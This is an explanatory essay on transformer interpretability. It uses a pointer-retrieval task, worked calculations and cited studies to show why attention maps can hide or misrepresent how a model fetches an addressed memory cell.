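# Why attention maps can hide how a transformer retrieves a pointed-to memory cell

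## The pointer task and the parts of an attention head

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, move information between parts of the input by taking weighted averages. An attention map is a table of the weights a transformer computes for a given input. The weights are easy to print and look like a record of which parts of the input the network used, so many researchers read them that way. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, call this a standard approach to interpreting language models, but argue that it neglects the vectors the weights multiply.

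Retrieval tasks provide a firm basis for examining the disagreement, because the task determines which part of the input matters. The pointer task is nearly the smallest example.

### The task

The input is a string of memory bits followed by an address, or pointer, and the model must output the memory bit at that address. A memory cell is an input position that stores one item, here a bit. Dereferencing a pointer means fetching the content of the cell it points to. Four memory cells need a two-bit address. If the cells 00, 01, 10 and 11 store 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the address is 10, the correct output is 1.

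This form of the task comes from *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference*, a post in an online series that also exists as a textbook, *Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*. The book is teaching material and does not claim to present new research, so its trained models are demonstrations. A model that ignores the address and outputs the majority bit is right about 69% of the time on four random cells, so the post slightly overstates the case when it says that a model with no lookup mechanism can only guess. This advantage over guessing shrinks as the memory grows, and only a lookup comes near 100%.

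Researchers have used closely related tasks for some years. *Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark in which the leftmost number of a sequence is the pointer, and its value determines which later position holds the answer. That pointer is a single symbol, whereas the address in the pointer task covers several positions, and this difference matters a good deal.

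### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A token is one unit of input, here a single 0 or 1, and its position is its place in the sequence. In the four-cell task, positions 1 to 4 hold the memory and positions 5 and 6 hold the address. Position 6, the last, is also the readout position, where the model produces its answer.

The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector that encodes the token and its position. From then on it keeps one vector per position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds a result back, so the vector at any position is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added there.

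A standard layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. The MLP works on each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also describes. For the readout position to deliver the content of cell 10, one or more attention heads must therefore move it from position 3, directly or through other positions. This follows from the architecture, before any training, and is a large part of why it is tempting to use attention maps as evidence.

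### What one head computes

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. To update position i, the head multiplies the residual stream there by W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the residual stream at every available position j by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length, gives a score s_ij. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

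α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_n exp(s_in)

In GPT-style models, the sum covers only positions up to i. The share α_ij is called the attention weight, and the head's attention map is the table of these weights for every pair of positions. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a position that scores 4 higher than another gets about 55 times the weight, whether the scores are 4 and 0 or 104 and 100.

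The head averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the average by W_O. Because both steps are linear, their order makes no difference, and the output of the whole attention layer at position i is a plain double sum over heads h and positions j, the form in which Cunningham and Muça Cirone write it:

o_i = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^(h) · x_j W_V^(h) W_O^(h)

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, after a normalisation step in most models. The product x_j W_V W_O is the projected value vector, which the head would add to the residual stream if it attended to position j with weight 1.

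The formula separates into two parts. W_Q and W_K affect only the weights α_ij, so they determine where the head attends; Elhage and colleagues call them the QK circuit. W_V and W_O affect only the projected value vectors, so they determine what the head writes from an attended position; these form the OV circuit. An attention map shows only the weights α_ij, the output of the QK circuit, so it contains no information about the OV circuit.

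The same paper describes a thought experiment in which one runs a model that has attention but no MLPs, records every attention map, and then runs the model again with the maps frozen at the recorded values. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the input tokens, and the attention weights are among its coefficients. The weights alone therefore can't show how important a term is, because that also depends on the size of what the coefficient multiplies.

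### The lookup worked by hand

Two layers can solve the four-cell task with weights simple enough to choose by hand. In this construction, −1 stands for the bit 0 and +1 for the bit 1, an encoding that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists among those convenient for feed-forward layers. Each memory cell carries its own address in this code, so cell 10 carries (+1, −1). *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) uses such codes as memory pointers because a code's dot product with itself equals its number of entries, while its dot product with any other code is smaller.

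Layer 1 gathers the address at position 6, the readout position. One head attends from position 6 to position 5 and writes the first address bit into a reserved coordinate of the residual stream. Another head attends from position 6 to itself and writes the second bit into a neighbouring coordinate. Both heads select by position alone, so their attention maps look the same for every input. For the address 10, the two coordinates at position 6 now hold (+1, −1).

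Layer 2 fetches the bit. Its query is the gathered address at scale 2, which is (2, −2). This scale already includes the usual division by a square root. The keys are the cells' codes. Suppose the keys at positions 5 and 6 score so low that their attention weights are negligible. With the memory 0, 1, 1, 0, the numbers are as follows.

| Cell | Key | Stored bit | Score | Attention weight | Amount written to the answer coordinate |
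|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| 01 | (−1, +1) | 1 | −4 | 0.0003 | +0.0003 |
| 10 | (+1, −1) | 1 | 4 | 0.964 | +0.964 |
| 11 | (+1, +1) | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | −0.018 |

The weight of 0.964 is exp(4), or 54.6, divided by the sum of all four exponentials, 56.6. The OV circuit copies each stored bit, as −1 or +1, into one coordinate that the model uses for its answer. The total in that coordinate is about 0.93, which is positive, so the model correctly outputs 1.

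Here the attention map makes the retrieval easy to read. The map's row for the readout position has one bright entry, on the addressed cell, and if the address changes to 11, it moves to the neighbouring cell. Training can produce the same pattern. In the small two-layer model of *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference*, the relevant head puts almost all its weight on the addressed cell.

In this design, the addressed cell needs more than half of the attention weight for the lookup to work on every memory. If that cell has weight α and every other cell stores the opposite bit, the total is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, which has the right sign only when α exceeds 0.5. The weight on the addressed cell falls slowly as the memory grows. With b address bits and the same scale of 2, it is 0.982 to the power b, or about 0.90 for a memory of 64 cells. A map in which the addressed cell has a weight of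 0.2 therefore does not show the same mechanism with more cells. Either the lookup fails on some memories or something else contributes to it.

The figure of one half is specific to this design, not a general law. In the read operation of *Looped Transformers*, the pointer at the reading position and the codes at the memory positions sit in separate coordinates, but the query and key matrices add the two sets of coordinates together. The reading position therefore has the pointer as both its query and its key. It matches itself and its target equally well, so the softmax gives each half of the attention, and the head writes the average of their contents. The MLP then doubles this average and subtracts the reading position's previous content, which leaves the target's content, up to an error that a sharper softmax makes as small as desired. The retrieval works even though half of the attention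 goes to the reading position instead of the target.

### Why one layer cannot route by a spread-out address

Without layer 1, the query at position 6 depends only on that position's initial content, the second address bit. The first address bit is at position 5, and neither the query nor the keys of the memory cells contain it. So the ratio between the weights on cells 00 and 10 is the same whichever value that bit takes. The bit can change the weight on position 5, but this scales the weights on all the memory cells by the same factor.

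*Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* gives a short version of this argument and calls the obstacle structural, not a matter of capacity. That is right about routing and too strong about the task. A single layer with enough room can carry the entire memory to the readout position, say with one head for each cell, and leave the selection to the MLP. For four cells this is cheap. (Its attention maps would be identical for every address, incidentally, although the model would answer every question correctly.)

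Doing this in one layer takes a large model when the memory is large. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves this for a related task, in which the model must find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. The proof uses a two-person game in which Alice has a string of k bits and Bob has an index. After one message from Alice, Bob must name the bit at that index. Alice has to send at least k bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong for one of them at any index where they differ.

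Suppose a one-layer transformer solves the task, and let Alice hold the stored bits of its input and Bob the rest. A head's output is one sum over positions divided by another, so Alice can add up her share of each sum and send Bob only the totals, and Bob can finish the computation. The length of her message is proportional to the product of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the bits of numerical precision. If the transformer always answers correctly, then so does Bob, which means this product must grow at least in proportion to k. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, constant width and precision that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, adapt the argument to finding the next node in a graph and interpret the product as the number of bits that one attention layer can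 deliver to a single position.

The argument requires that Alice know the query or that there be few possible queries. The four-cell task has two, one for each value of the bit at position 6, so she sends two sets of totals and the bound still holds with a smaller constant. If the address is a single token at the readout position, there are as many possible queries as cells, and the argument no longer gives a useful bound.

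In that case one small layer really is enough. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, proved it for a task they named index lookup, where the input is N symbols followed by one token p and the output is the symbol at position p. They take N nearly orthogonal vectors, which fit into a space whose dimension grows only as log N. Each vector has a dot product of at least 3/4 with itself and at most 1/4 with any other. The same vector serves as the key of position p and, multiplied by a factor η, as the query of the token p. The addressed position then gets a weight of at least

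exp(3η/4) / (exp(3η/4) + N exp(η/4))

which reaches 3/4 once η is at least 2 ln(3N). An MLP recovers the symbol from there. The result only shows that suitable weights exist, but training finds a solution too: one-layer models of width 64 reached near-perfect accuracy within a few thousand steps, in experiments with sequences of 20 to 400 symbols. It helps that each cell keeps its address and its content together. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) singles out this arrangement, with key and value at the same position, as one where a single attention layer can retrieve the value directly.

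Even when the index is a single token, its position affects whether one small attention layer can retrieve the bit. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) shows that one softmax layer of constant size solves the task when the index is at the end, where the model computes its answer. When the index is at the front and a separate end token is the readout position, one layer fails unless its size grows with the memory, but two small layers succeed. The researchers also trained models on 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits, with five random seeds for each length. One-layer softmax models learned the task perfectly in every run with the index at the end and in no run with the index at the front. Two-layer models with the causal mask of GPT-style models learned the front version every time. Kozachinskiy and colleagues warn that a failed training run does not prove impossibility. This caveat is especially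 relevant at 8 bits, where a somewhat wider layer could carry all the bits to the readout position.

The full address must be present at the readout position when the head forms its query. If it is not, an earlier layer has to bring it there. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition, because the output of an earlier head enters the query of a later one.

### Where a head attends, what it writes, what the answer depends on

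The question "Which cell did the model use?" can mean at least three things. It can ask where a head attends, which is given by the head's attention weights. It can ask what the head writes from a position, which is the attention weight times the projected value vector. It can also ask which cells, activations or connections have a causal influence on the answer. Experimenters measure this influence by changing one of them, keeping the rest of the input the same, and observing how much the output changes. For cells, they usually use a counterfactual input, which is a copy of the input with one controlled change.

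For the memory cells in the worked example, the three answers agree. Cell 10 has a weight of 0.964 and contributes +0.964. Flipping its bit moves the total in the answer coordinate from 0.93 to −1.00 and changes the output. Flipping the bit in cell 00 moves the total from 0.93 to 0.96 and leaves the output the same.

For the address bits, attention weight and influence on the output already disagree. The layer 2 head gives position 5 almost no weight and writes almost nothing from it. Yet flipping the bit at position 5 changes the address to 00, the total to −0.93 and the output from 1 to 0. Position 5 affects the output through layer 1, which feeds into the layer 2 query, and the attention map of the head that fetches the bit has no entry for that route. A reader who knows the design will not be misled, because the layer 1 map shows the missing step, but nobody has such a design for a trained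 model.

Two interventions inside the network help fill the gap. Patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. Cunningham and Muça Cirone, for example, set the projected value vectors of chosen tokens to zero.

A larger memory and a deeper network show why such tools are needed. *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* (2026) reports that a pointer model trained in this setting almost always returns the addressed bit, even though, for most addresses, its attention from the readout position barely concentrates on the addressed cell.

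## How a model can fetch the right cell while its attention looks diffuse

*Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* describes an experiment that started with the small two-layer model with legible attention maps, then enlarged the memory. The author expected the same design to keep working, but at some memory size the two-layer model stopped learning the task. It stayed a little above chance, and neither widening the model nor training it longer helped. A three-layer model with the same width and training budget solved the task.

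*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, from June 2026, examines this deeper model, whose attention barely concentrates on the right cell for most addresses. In its experiments, flipping the bit in the addressed cell made the output follow the new value about 99.5% of the time. Flipping any other cell changed the output about 0.5% of the time.

To find the lookup inside the model, the author patched the residual stream between two runs whose inputs differ only in the addressed bit. In the run with the flipped bit, the author replaced the residual stream at one layer and position with the one from the original run, then checked whether the original answer came back. Repeating this for every layer and position showed the bit's value moving from the addressed cell towards the readout position through successive layers.

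The paper also reports two guesses that the data refuted. One was that a particular layer refines a lookup that earlier layers begin, and the other was that the heads divide the addresses among themselves. In the looser account that remains, the extra depth assembles the query in several stages, and the fetch is distributed in a way that the attention maps do not show.

This is one author's teaching example, built with the pure-Python library that accompanies *Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*. The posts leave the details to Chapters 6 and 7 of that book. They omit the memory sizes, widths, number of heads, length of training, number of random seeds, and the measurements that refuted the two guesses. They also don't report how much attention the addressed cell received, so "barely concentrates" could mean a weight of 0.3 or 0.03.

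Two layers can probably represent a query sharp enough for a larger memory, although the posts blame the stall on their inability to build one. The hand-built design from the previous section extends to any memory size if layer 1 has one head per address bit, and with 1,024 cells it still gives the addressed cell a weight of about 0.83. Training may have failed to find such a design, or the model may have had fewer heads than address bits. With too few heads, a single head would have to pack several bits into one weighted sum, and extra width might not help. The series distinguishes what an architecture permits from what gradient descent can find, and the stall is probably a failure of gradient descent.

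### What the flip test proves

The post concludes from the flip test that the model "reads exactly the addressed cell and nothing else", and calls this airtight. That is close to true of how the output behaves, but the conclusion goes too far as a claim about what the model reads.

The correct answer depends only on the addressed cell, so any accurate model passes the test, whatever happens inside it. Suppose a model errs on a fraction ε of random inputs. Flipping one memory bit of a random input produces an equally random input, so the model also errs on a fraction ε of the flipped inputs. After a flip of the addressed bit, the output therefore matches the new value with probability 1 − ε. A flip elsewhere leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the output can change only if the model is wrong on one of the two inputs, which happens at most 2ε of the time. Accuracy alone therefore predicts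 the reported figures, since a model with 99.5% accuracy must match the new value after 99.5% of flips to the addressed bit and change its output after at most 1% of flips elsewhere.

The test rules out shortcuts such as outputting the majority bit, but the accuracy also rules them out. An average can hide a failure at one address. With 64 cells, a model that is perfect on 63 addresses and wrong a third of the time on the last one also scores 99.5%.

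The residual-stream trace shows which layers move the bit and which positions, if any, it passes through between the addressed cell and the readout position. The start and end points follow from the set-up. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the addressed cell, so patching any other position cannot restore the answer. After the last layer, the model uses only the readout position. The trace is therefore less informative than it seems, because every accurate transformer will show the bit travelling between these two positions.

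But the trace follows only the bit that differs between the runs. If the model had carried every other cell to the readout position too, both runs would contain the same copies, and the trace would look no different. Neither test, then, can tell a model that routes the addressed bit from one that gathers the whole memory and selects from it afterwards. (Interventions that change the address can.)

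The post attributes the weak attention to retrieval being spread across heads and layers, and to value projections, which can suppress a heavily attended cell or amplify a lightly attended one. It reports no measurements of the value projections in this model. Two simpler mechanisms would also pass both tests. The constructions below illustrate these mechanisms with hand-picked numbers and are not reconstructions of the trained model.

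### A weight of a few per cent can be enough

Take a single head that attends to n memory cells. The addressed cell scores Δ higher than the others, which all score the same. Its attention weight is then

α = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^−Δ)

With the margin Δ fixed at 4, the weight on the correct cell falls quickly as the memory grows, because each new cell adds a term to the sum in the softmax's denominator. The hand-built model in the previous section avoids most of this decline. Its keys are binary codes, so a cell whose address differs in three bits scores 12 lower rather than 4, and adds much less to the sum. Assuming that every other cell scores exactly 4 lower therefore gives a steeper decline, but the assumption is natural when all the keys differ from each other by about the same amount.

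As before, the head writes +1 or −1 for each stored bit. The addressed cell contributes α in the correct direction. The other cells contribute (1 − α)/(n − 1) each, with random signs if the memory is random, so they largely cancel. Their sum typically has size (1 − α)/√(n − 1).

| Cells | Weight on the addressed cell | Typical noise from the others | Random memories answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
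| 8 | 0.89 | 0.04 | all |
| 64 | 0.46 | 0.07 | practically all |
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 0.03 | about 95% |

With 64 cells, the addressed cell already gets less than half of the attention, so this head fails on some memories. It fails only when at least 59 of the other 63 cells hold the opposite bit, which happens in fewer than one in ten trillion random memories, so no ordinary test set would contain a failure. With 1,024 cells, the head gives 95% of its attention to the wrong cells and still usually produces the right sign.

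A margin of about 4.4 would raise the accuracy for 1,024 cells to 99.5%, the figure from the flip test, but the weight on the addressed cell would be only about 0.07. As the number of cells n grows, the margin must grow as ln n to keep that weight constant, but only half as fast to keep accuracy constant on random memories. A margin larger than accuracy requires would bring a trained model little benefit, so its attention maps can become more diffuse as n grows while its answers stay correct.

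Dilution of this kind can still be detected in the attention map. In the 99.5% example, the addressed cell has a small weight, but it is about 80 times the weight of any other cell. Someone looking for a weight near 1 would miss it but could find it by ranking the cells in the row. In a smaller memory, the absolute weight is also noticeable. With 64 cells, a single head needs a weight of about 0.25 on the addressed cell to reach 99.5%. If the June 2026 model had a memory of that size, and either its weights were much lower or the wrong cell often ranked first, dilution in one head cannot be the whole explanation.

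The noise exists only because the competing positions hold bits of the same kind as the target, and other positions may contribute nothing. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) studies sequences in which a model must recall the last bit written and skip the instructions marked "ignore". If the ignored tokens occupy their own directions in the residual stream, the value matrix can remove them, so the weighted average depends only on the writes. A later normalisation step restores the average's size. Dilution then need not affect the prediction, however long the input grows, as long as the number of writes stays bounded.

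### Dispersion in trained models

The fading of attention weights as inputs get longer is often called dispersion. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that dispersion is unavoidable when the attention scores are bounded. If all scores lie within a range of width δ, no weight among n positions can exceed e^δ/n, because the softmax numerator is at most e^δ times each term in the denominator. They also show that if a transformer has a finite set of possible input vectors, the scores in every head have such a bound, however long the input. That result does not cover a family of pointer models whose address codes lengthen with the memory, because each new memory size adds new input vectors.

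The bound is tight enough to matter at ordinary lengths. The researchers gave the language model Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured δ in all its heads. It averaged 5.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. For a query that sees all 4,000 tokens, a spread of 5.7 caps the weight on any single token at about 7%. Heads near the top of the range have no such limit.

Veličković and colleagues prove that dispersion must eventually cause errors as well. Their proof uses an input where one item differs from all the others, much like a memory in which every rival holds the opposite bit. It relies on the odd item's weight falling below the precision of the computer's arithmetic, which takes roughly 2.5 billion items with a spread of 5.7 and 32-bit numbers. Attention must therefore be diffuse at thousands of positions, but errors are guaranteed only at billions. Between those lengths, whether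 errors occur depends on the model.

Veličković and colleagues trained a one-head model on sets of up to 16 items to output the class of the item with the largest value. Accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items but had already fallen to 89.7% on 128. It was 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. Dispersion is one cause of this drop. Another is that the values come from a fixed interval, so the largest and second-largest lie closer together in a larger set, and the margin between their scores shrinks. In a pointer task the addresses are discrete, so the second-best match need not get any closer as the number of cells grows.

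*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) derives the same requirement for a target among near-tied distractors. The margin must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the context length, or the target's weight vanishes. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that this requirement comes from softmax, not from retrieval in general, by analysing α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that gives low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. With α-entmax, the relevant positions keep their weights at any context length once the margin passes a fixed threshold.

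*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the attention weight on the correct document can fall before the answers suffer. The researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000. At layer 19, where the model commits to the first digit of the code, they separated the attention output into the part from the correct document and the rest. The table gives the size of the correct document's part relative to the whole output, and the share of queries answered correctly on MS MARCO, a standard search dataset.

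| Documents | Correct document's part of the layer 19 output | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about 36%, but that output came from the wrong documents. Accuracy fell partly because the search became harder. A conventional retriever built from the same base model and trained on the same data also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%. With 2,500 documents, though, the language model stayed within nine percentage points of that retriever, even though the correct document supplied a fifth of the output.

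The scores often identified the correct document even when the output was wrong. At least one head in layer 19 scored the correct document highest for 51% of queries with 2,500 documents and 33% with 5,000. With 10,000, this fell to 8%, so the signal in the scores had mostly disappeared too.

Gollapudi and colleagues then trained a version that multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of documents, as the theory requires. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to roughly 17%, close to the conventional retriever. Yet the correct document received only 0.019 of the attention in layer 19, up from 0.0018. Both values would look like zero on an ordinary heat map, so the map would hide the improvement.

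The same remedy works on simpler searches. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) tests models on finding a planted item in a long text. At 64,000 tokens, scaling the queries logarithmically raised accuracy from 1% to 100% for a single item, and from 0% to 83% when the text held several competing keys. Sharper attention was not enough for a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments. Accuracy on that task rose only from 0% to 21% at 64,000 tokens, and the scaled model reached only 19% even at 16,000 tokens.

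Dilution also complicates one way to measure how much of its input a model uses. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, kept only the N most attended tokens at every head, layer and query of existing language models, and looked for the smallest N that preserved performance. On a question-answering task, they held the supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background text. The fact's tokens fell in the attention ranking and lost weight, and in several models N had to grow substantially. In Qwen, the effect was weaker and uneven.

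In language-modelling tests by Mudarisov and colleagues, rescaling the retained attention weights to sum to 1 again could greatly reduce the number of tokens required. The model had seemed to need hundreds of tokens partly because they kept its output at the right size. Diffuse attention is therefore poor evidence that a model needs information from many tokens.

### Selection after attention

In the diluted lookup, attention still selects the cell, though the selection is only faintly visible in the map. If the model instead gathers every cell and an MLP makes the selection, the map no longer shows which cell was selected.

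In the four-cell task, suppose a head at the readout position attends uniformly, with a weight of 1/6 on each of the six positions. This is useful only if each cell's bit has its own direction. The original embeddings don't provide that, because each is a token vector plus a position vector, and averaging them reveals how many 1s the memory holds but not where they are. An MLP in an earlier layer must first combine the token and position information. At position 3, for example, it writes the stored bit into a coordinate reserved for cell 10. It also gives each of the two address bits its own coordinate.

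After the uniform head has run and its output matrix has multiplied the result by 6, the readout position holds the complete input: four memory bits and two address bits, here written as 0 and 1. An MLP then has one hidden unit for each cell c:

h_c = ReLU(m_c + match_1 + match_2 − 2)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The bit stored in cell c is m_c. match_1 is 1 if the first address bit equals the first bit of c's own address and 0 otherwise, and match_2 is defined the same way for the second bit. Each match is a linear function of one address bit, so the MLP's input weights can compute it. A unit can be positive only when both address bits match and the stored bit is 1. For the memory 0, 1, 1, 0 and the address 10, the units compute the following.

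| Cell | Stored bit | match_1 | match_2 | Sum minus 2 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The hidden units add up to 1, which is the value of the addressed bit. The same arithmetic works for all 64 combinations of memory and address, and the attention map is identical in every one.

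This model reads all four cells and discards three, but it still passes the flip test perfectly. Its residual-stream trace also makes it look as if it reads only the addressed cell, because the bit is at that cell until the uniform head runs and at the readout position afterwards.

This version of gathering needs a lot of width, with one direction and one hidden unit per cell, and even cleverer encodings cannot avoid the limit described earlier on how many bits one attention layer can deliver to a single position. Whether the June 2026 model had enough room depends on its width and memory size, but two details make pure gathering unlikely there. Widening the two-layer model did not help, although gathering needs width. The attention also failed to concentrate for most addresses, which suggests that it did concentrate for some, whereas uniform attention would treat them all alike.

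A mixture of attention and MLP computation fits better. In a memory of 64 cells, attention could use three address bits to narrow the search to eight cells, with a weight of about 1/8 on each, and an MLP could use the other three bits to choose among them. The attention map would then show a faint group of cells that includes the right one but doesn't single it out. The posts neither confirm nor exclude this.

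### Trained networks that work this way

Constant attention is enough for some tasks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. The transformers learned the task with ordinary attention and also with attention fixed in advance, where the attention map could contain no information about the input.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out how the fixed-attention network does it. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, (cos ka, sin ka), and attention averages the two points. With s for the sum a + b and d for the difference a − b, the average is

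cos(kd/2) · (cos(ks/2), sin(ks/2))

The averaged point lies in the direction of half the sum. The MLP doubles the angle, and each candidate answer c gets a score of |cos(kd/2)| · cos(k(s − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. The network does this for several values of k at once. *The Clock and the Pizza* confirmed the doubling by listing the MLP's outputs for every input. Because this computation happens inside the MLP, explaining how it works took a separate investigation.

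Modular addition is not a lookup, because it uses both of its inputs, but it shows that a difference in attention can matter less than it appears to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compared networks of both kinds and found that they follow the same abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, though their low-level details differ.

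Bracket matching is closer to the pointer task. In a Dyck language, every string consists of correctly nested brackets of several types. To predict which closing bracket may come next, a model must recover the type of the last unmatched open bracket. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a model can succeed without the intuitive attention pattern, which resembles a stack and has a high weight on that bracket.

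Their theorem applies to two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and nesting depth. To predict optimally at every length, such a model must satisfy a balance condition, which requires the scores of the opening and closing brackets in each matched pair to differ by an amount that does not depend on the query. This is because matched pairs are irrelevant to predicting the next bracket. If a pair left any residue in the attention output, inserting enough copies of the pair would make the residue outweigh everything else. The two brackets' contributions must therefore cancel, and a fixed difference in score lets them cancel for every query.

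Many attention patterns meet this condition, including a completely uniform one. With uniform attention, the matched pairs cancel, and the sum retains the unmatched open brackets, encoded by type and depth. The MLP then selects the last of them, so selection again happens after attention. A normalisation step offsets dilution by restoring the size of the sum. The existence proof gives the MLP six layers, which is generous, but ordinary training also produced models that reached more than 99% accuracy with attention fixed to be uniform.

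Unconstrained training rarely produced stacks. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models from 40 random starting points and measured how much their attention patterns differed on the same string of brackets. The average squared distance between two models' patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for two random patterns. All the models predicted the final bracket with at least 97% accuracy.

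The paper calls such patterns "nearly random", meaning that successful models are free to differ in their attention patterns. It does not mean that a finished model would keep working if its attention were scrambled, since its MLP has adapted to the pattern it has. The freedom also depends on the architecture. When the researchers fixed the first layer to a simple encoding of type and depth, the average distance dropped to 0.24. The pattern also mattered on strings longer than those used in training. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, around 16 times the training length, models that violated the balance condition less were more accurate, and adding a penalty for violations improved them. The attention weights therefore held useful information, though not in the form of a high weight on the relevant bracket.

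### When the diffuse layer does nothing

A layer with a diffuse attention map may be idle rather than performing a hidden lookup. This was the case in the models Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) describe in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They trained 45 transformers, each with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters, on sequences built from groups of three tokens. One token in each group stood for a cause and the other two for its effects, in shuffled order. To predict a cause that follows both effects, a model has to combine evidence from two positions.

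Every model ended up with one layer whose attention was concentrated and one whose attention was close to uniform. The concentrated layer was the first in 31 models and the second in 14. Mohammadpour and Franke ran pairs of inputs that called for different predictions and copied one layer's attention output at the last token from one run into the other. They measured how much of the difference between the two predictions this transferred. The concentrated layer transferred a large part of it and the diffuse layer almost none. Copying both layers' outputs gave the same result as copying the concentrated layer's alone. Most of the remaining difference did not pass through attention, since copying the residual stream that bypasses the attention layer transferred 0.469 of the difference between the predictions.

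These patches track a difference in the last token, so they show less directly what each layer fetches from the earlier token. A second analysis addresses this. Before the concentrated layer ran, the residual stream at the second token of a group contained essentially nothing from the first token, and afterwards the two tokens contributed to it about equally.

The working layer's attention map is also uninformative, but for a different reason. Mohammadpour and Franke found that its pattern depends on position, not on which tokens are there. The layer roughly averages the two tokens' vectors, which carry the evidence. Two effects that favour the same cause reinforce each other and two that disagree cancel, but the attention weights are the same in both cases.

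## What an attention weight says about a cell's effect on the output

Attention can be diffuse whether a layer is performing a lookup successfully or doing nothing, so a map's appearance is weak evidence for either. It helps to ask the narrower question of how much one head's output changes when one cell changes, and how that change relates to the cell's attention weight.

### Two paths through one head

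A head at the readout position i outputs o, the weighted average of the cells' projected value vectors, where u_j is the vector for cell j. We hold the head's query fixed, ignore the normalisation step, and add a small vector δ to the residual stream at cell j.

The projected value vector changes by δ W_V W_O, and the head passes on a share α_ij of that change. The key changes too, which shifts the cell's score by

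Δs = q_i · (δ W_K) / √d

where d is the length of the query. The higher score raises the weight on cell j by α_ij (1 − α_ij) Δs and lowers the weight on every other position n by α_ij α_in Δs. Multiplying each of these changes by the projected value vector at its position, and adding them up, gives α_ij Δs (u_j − o). In total:

Δo ≈ α_ij · δ W_V W_O + α_ij · Δs · (u_j − o)

The value path, on the left, carries new content at the old weight, while the key path, on the right, carries the old content at a new weight. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) derives the same split for models that attend over the outputs of their own earlier layers. Training also depends on the difference u_j − o. According to *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), gradient descent raises a position's score when its value would help more than the head's current average does.

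Both paths contain the factor α_ij, so if the weight is near zero, a small change to the cell barely changes this head's output, unless the matrices have very large entries. A weight on its own supports little more than this conclusion, which applies only to one head with a fixed query. The cell may still affect the model's output through other heads, and address bits affect it through the query.

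It also covers only small changes. If the score of a cell rises by Δs, its new weight is

α e^Δs / (1 − α + α e^Δs)

so a rise of 5 takes a weight of 0.01 to 0.60, where the linear estimate gives 0.06. In the hand-built four-cell model, with memory 0, 1, 1, 0 and address 10, cell 11 has a weight of only 0.018. Suppose an experimenter overwrites its address code with that of cell 10. Its score rises from 0 to 4, and the two cells now get a weight of 0.495 each. They store opposite bits and cancel, the total in the answer coordinate drops from 0.93 to −0.01, and the output flips to 0. The linear estimate predicts a total of 0.79. Nothing in the original attention map would warn of this.

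In that model, the attention weight α does measure a stored bit's influence on the output. The keys contain only addresses, so flipping a stored bit doesn't change the score. The flip affects the output only through the value path, which is exact for a change of any size, so the output changes by 2α. A trained model may not separate addresses from contents as cleanly.

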